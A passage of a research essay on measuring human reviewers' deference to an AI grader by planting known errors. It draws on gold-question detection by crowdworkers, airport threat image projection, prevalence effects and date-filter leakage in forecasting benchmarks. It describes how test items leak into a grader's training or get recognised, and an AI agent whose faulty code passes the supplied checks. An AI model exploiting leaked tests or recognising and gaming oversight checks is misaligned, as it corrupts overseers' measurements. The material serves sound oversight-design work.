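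Leaks also push the corrected figure for the grader's accuracy toward the raw agreement rate. If the grader is right on 70 percent of ordinary items, this reviewer agrees with it on 85 percent. With a quarter of the test answers leaked, the corrected figure is 79 percent.

A grader that trained on the test items will make fewer mistakes on them than on new material. The remaining mistakes may be unusually hard to spot, which would make reviewers look more deferential than they are. Alternatively, the grader's explanations for wrong verdicts may be unconvincing because it has learned the right answers, which would make reviewers look less deferential than they are. The effect on reviewers' skill scores is easier to predict, because they fall as the grader's accuracy rises. A reviewer who is right on 95 percent of items has a skill of 0.5 relative to a grader that is right on 90 percent. If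 training has raised the grader to 98 percent on the test items, the same reviewer's skill is −1.5.

### Crowdworkers who identify gold questions

People who do online piecework have a strong reason to identify the gold questions, since they can lose the job by failing them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a tool that would let workers identify them together. A plug-in in each worker's browser turns every question into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server, which counts how often each fingerprint appears. Gold questions are expensive to write, so employers reuse them, and the most frequent fingerprints probably belong to gold questions. Similar questions get similar fingerprints, so changing a few details does not hide a reused question.

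Checco and colleagues tried the method on the records of a real job with 230 workers and 13,371 questions, of which 4.3 percent were gold. Five people had judged each ordinary question, which leaves about 21 judgments for each gold question, a difference the server could detect. In a simulation where all the workers colluded by using the plug-in and working only on the flagged questions, they saved about half their time. Their measured accuracy fell by about 4 percent and stayed above the 70 percent needed to keep the job. If only a tenth of the workers colluded, they would save hardly any time.

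A team reviewing an automated grader's verdicts may be able to identify the planted errors without any software. If ten reviewers divide the ordinary verdicts among themselves but all see the same 50 planted errors, those errors are the only items that any two reviewers share, so two colleagues who compare notes can pick them out. The designer can hide this pattern by also giving some ordinary items to several reviewers, but must then pay for the same review more than once.

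Real workers were less cynical than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues gave 244 people the tricky task of deciding whether customer reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. Each page had five questions, one of them gold. For one group, the plug-in flagged every gold question correctly. These workers spent longer on the flagged questions than a control group did, but their average accuracy on whole pages was higher, at 87.3 percent against 79.4. The paper reports a jump in accuracy on the ordinary questions from 64 to 92 percent after the first three pages. I doubt that figure, because the whole-page averages fit better if the paper's labels for gold and ordinary questions are swapped. Under either reading, accuracy on the ordinary questions did not fall.

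This helps an employer who wants accurate labels, but it is a problem for anyone measuring deference, because people who take extra care over the tests will catch more planted errors than real ones. For a third group, the plug-in flagged only a third of the gold questions with high confidence, flagged another third with low confidence and missed the rest. This group's speed and accuracy were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. Reviewers who have only a vague sense of which items are tests may therefore distort the estimate only slightly.

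### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have planted errors in ordinary work for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. The security screener is supposed to spot it, and then gets feedback from the system. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice and managers would have no way to measure their performance. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener who detects too few of the false threats has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

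The method depends on the false threats looking real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of these images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24 percent had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26 percent showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these faults in 34 percent of the images.

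When the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray, 65 percent of images had a fault, compared with 8 percent when it placed the threat in a bag. A badly placed object is less conspicuous in a crowded bag because it is hard to see what lies above what. The equivalent for a grader would be to plant errors in long, complicated answers, where a wrong verdict does not stand out. But if tests appeared only there, reviewers could learn to check short answers less carefully. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend keeping some false threats in trays for the same reason.

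Screeners at this airport detected 88 percent of the false threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates the share of real threats the screeners would catch, since the unrealistic images should be easier to detect. They still consider the figure useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on the false threats also do better on a certification test. By the same reasoning, crude planted errors can show which reviewer on a team defers most, while understating how often the team as a whole defers.

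### Why frequent errors make reviewers more alert

Even perfectly disguised planted errors change the raters' work, because they make errors more common. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and security officers. It matters in breast screening because, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer.

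People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they search less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people who rarely met a target looked at fewer objects and decided more quickly that nothing was there. They also became less willing to report a target, so false alarms fell along with detections.

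That reluctance can be quite reasonable. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd about an explanation, and this kind of oddity occurs in 60 percent of wrong verdicts and 10 percent of correct ones. If 5 percent of all verdicts are wrong, the chance that this one is wrong is

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24

so the reviewer should probably let it stand. If planted errors raise the share of wrong verdicts to 20 percent, the same clue makes the chance 60 percent, and the reviewer should reject it. The reviewer has not become any better at grading, but the test would record less deference.

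Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, showed that known-answer items can change how people judge the other items. They ran contests in which 290 people looked for cancerous white blood cells in medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and people learned after each of these whether they had been right. Cancerous cells made up 20 percent of the remaining images for every group, but either 20 or 50 percent of the known-answer images, depending on the group.

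With 20 percent, people missed around 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells in the remaining images and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 percent of the healthy ones. With 50 percent, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the remaining images had not changed. The feedback probably strengthened this effect, because it showed people how common the cancerous cells were. Reviewers who get no feedback have to infer that from the errors they notice, which may be why early mistakes did not make the crowdworkers in Beck, Eckman and colleagues' study more wary.

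Averaging over several people doesn't remove a bias they all share. In an earlier laboratory study that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51 percent of cancerous cells when only 10 percent of the images showed one. Using the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further.

Alertness may also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults made the supplied checks fail, while hidden faults passed them. People caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from only six people, and participants overall caught about 40 percent of hidden faults whether or not they had already met a visible failure.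 If the pattern is real, though, a reviewer who has just caught a planted error will look unusually hard at the next verdict. The designer should therefore space planted errors well apart.

### Leakage in tests on past forecasting questions

Once an answer exists, it is hard to keep people or models from finding it. Researchers who test AI forecasters often use questions that have already resolved, to avoid waiting months for outcomes, and let the system search only for pages from before the question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that restriction works by searching Google for each of 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with results filtered to pages dated before the question opened.

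For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. For 41 percent, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were higher, at 81 and 55 percent. Some sites had kept updating a page without changing its original date. Other pages carried the wrong date. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023, which answered the question. Omissions could also reveal an answer. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which showed that there had not been one by 2024.

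El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped a forecaster, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025:

| Pages supplied to the model | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.244 |
| **Only pages without leaks** | 0.242 |
| **Only pages with major leaks or the answer** | 0.108 |

The paper's summary gives the last figure as 0.10 and the leak-free figure as 0.24. Relative to the leak-free forecasts, the leaks produced a skill score of 0.55 without any improvement in forecasting. This is close to a worst case, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer, and showed the model only the leaky pages. The same model had also decided which pages leaked. An ordinary test would include both kinds of page, so the gain would probably be smaller. A reviewer who searches the web to check a known-answer item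 about a past event is exposed to the same pages.

A question can also leak its own answer, which Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call logical leakage in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. In their example, a time traveller from 2035 asks you to predict whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, and can already mark your answer. The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be certain until 2040. They estimate that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset and 10 percent in another have this problem. Their remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

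Questions that researchers write after the event have a related weakness, because news reports cover what happened far more than what didn't. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers were more than 80 percent accurate on that dataset's yes-or-no questions.

Reviewers can identify known-answer items by the same sort of deduction. The designer keeps only items with one defensible grade, so a clear-cut item in a stream of doubtful ones is more likely to be a test. To avoid this, the designer can draw test items at random from the ordinary work, have experts grade them, and then check how much the items kept differ from the rest. The designer can also test whether a simple classifier can tell planted errors from the grader's real mistakes. If it can, some reviewers will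 be able to as well.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Fresh, unpublished items are the most direct protection, but they are expensive. Krumdick and colleagues needed an hour per question. At that rate, a test with 50 planted errors and 50 correct verdicts would take 100 hours of expert time, and the team would have to retire the items once reviewers had seen them. In one of the jobs that Checco and colleagues studied, raising the share of gold questions from 4.4 to 12.4 percent would have added an estimated 54 percent to the cost. Rotating the existing items by always showing the least-used one next barely slowed the plug-in down.

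Fresh items prevent leaks through a grader's training only if they are newer than the grader. A developer's stated training cutoff is a poor guide. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. It may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October. A model's release date is a safer boundary, as long as nobody has since added newer facts to its instructions or given it a search tool.

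The strongest protection against leaks is to use questions whose answers do not exist yet, as ForecastBench does. A designer can have reviewers judge AI outputs that later events will settle, such as a prediction of next month's inflation figure or of the result of an experiment that a laboratory has not yet run. However, the designer can't plant errors, because they don't yet know which verdicts are wrong. If the grader is right 90 percent of the time, the team needs about 500 items to collect 50 wrong verdicts, and has to wait for the outcomes to identify them. A sensible verdict can also turn out wrong through bad luck, so accepting it is weaker evidence of deference than accepting a mistake in arithmetic. Probabilities and Brier scores suit these items better than a count of accepted errors. Few subjects supply such questions, and people may defer differently on forecasts than on medical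 advice, for example.

The work stays close to normal when planted errors are rare. If they make up 2 percent of the items and the grader gets 10 percent of the others wrong, reviewers see wrong verdicts about 12 percent of the time instead of 10, a difference they are unlikely to notice. Collecting 50 decisions on planted errors then takes 2,500 reviews, or more than 200 hours at five minutes each. That is practical where the reviews would happen anyway, but hard to justify for a one-off test.

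The designer can easily ask reviewers afterwards which items they thought were tests, by showing them a mixture of test items and ordinary ones and comparing how often they pick each. If they pick 30 percent of the tests and 10 percent of the ordinary items, they probably recognised some of the tests. The comparison should be between planted errors and real mistakes that reviewers also caught, because people may well conclude that an item was a test simply because its verdict was wrong. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. The airport screeners said that only 14 percent of images looked artificial in general, but that 24 percent had a flaw when they had to consider specific kinds of flaw.

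The best check on planted errors is to compare them with real errors found later. To find the real ones, experts need to regrade a random sample of reviewed verdicts without seeing what the grader or the reviewer decided. User complaints can't replace this sample because they mostly concern mistakes that reviewers accepted, so they would make any team look very deferential. If the grader is wrong 10 percent of the time, experts would have to regrade about 500 items to find 50 real mistakes. If reviewers had accepted 34 of those 50 but only 20 of 50 planted errors, the gap would be 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19. That would show that the planted errors were too easy to catch, but it would not give a precise estimate of how much easier they were.

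### Whether to tell reviewers

Telling reviewers that some verdicts are deliberately wrong will probably make them more careful, at least for a while. A team that plans to plant errors permanently can still tell everyone and measure the result. Airport screeners, for example, know about the false threats, which keep appearing every day, so their detection rate describes how they normally work. If the tests will stop after a month, the deference rate measured during announced testing is likely to be too low for the months that follow.

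Marking test questions openly can also improve the work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, crowdworkers drew boxes around the faces in photographs. The researchers tried paying for each face, paying bonuses, splitting up the task, having workers improve one another's boxes, and giving openly marked test questions with feedback. Only the test questions improved quality, and the best version raised accuracy by 7.5 percent over the ordinary task. But such tests train workers as much as they measure them. A reviewer who knows which item is a test has good reason to judge it independently, so the result is weak evidence of whether they defer on other items.

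Giving reviewers feedback on a test item means it can't be reused as a check, and feedback can also make them too suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. A team that announces its tests should therefore watch whether reviewers begin to reject correct verdicts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its full title that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so a team that mainly wants to catch more mistakes may do better to pay for a second review.

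Secrecy can also do harm. Checco and colleagues cite workplace research that links electronic surveillance with lower trust in management and, in some cases, less effort. Reviewers who discover an undisclosed test may also start looking for the next one. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers when they join that the team sometimes plants wrong verdicts and get their consent, but never say when or how many. None of these studies compared reviewers of AI grades who knew about planted errors with reviewers who did not. A large team could run that comparison by telling a random half of its reviewers about the planted errors, if it could stop the two halves from talking to each other.
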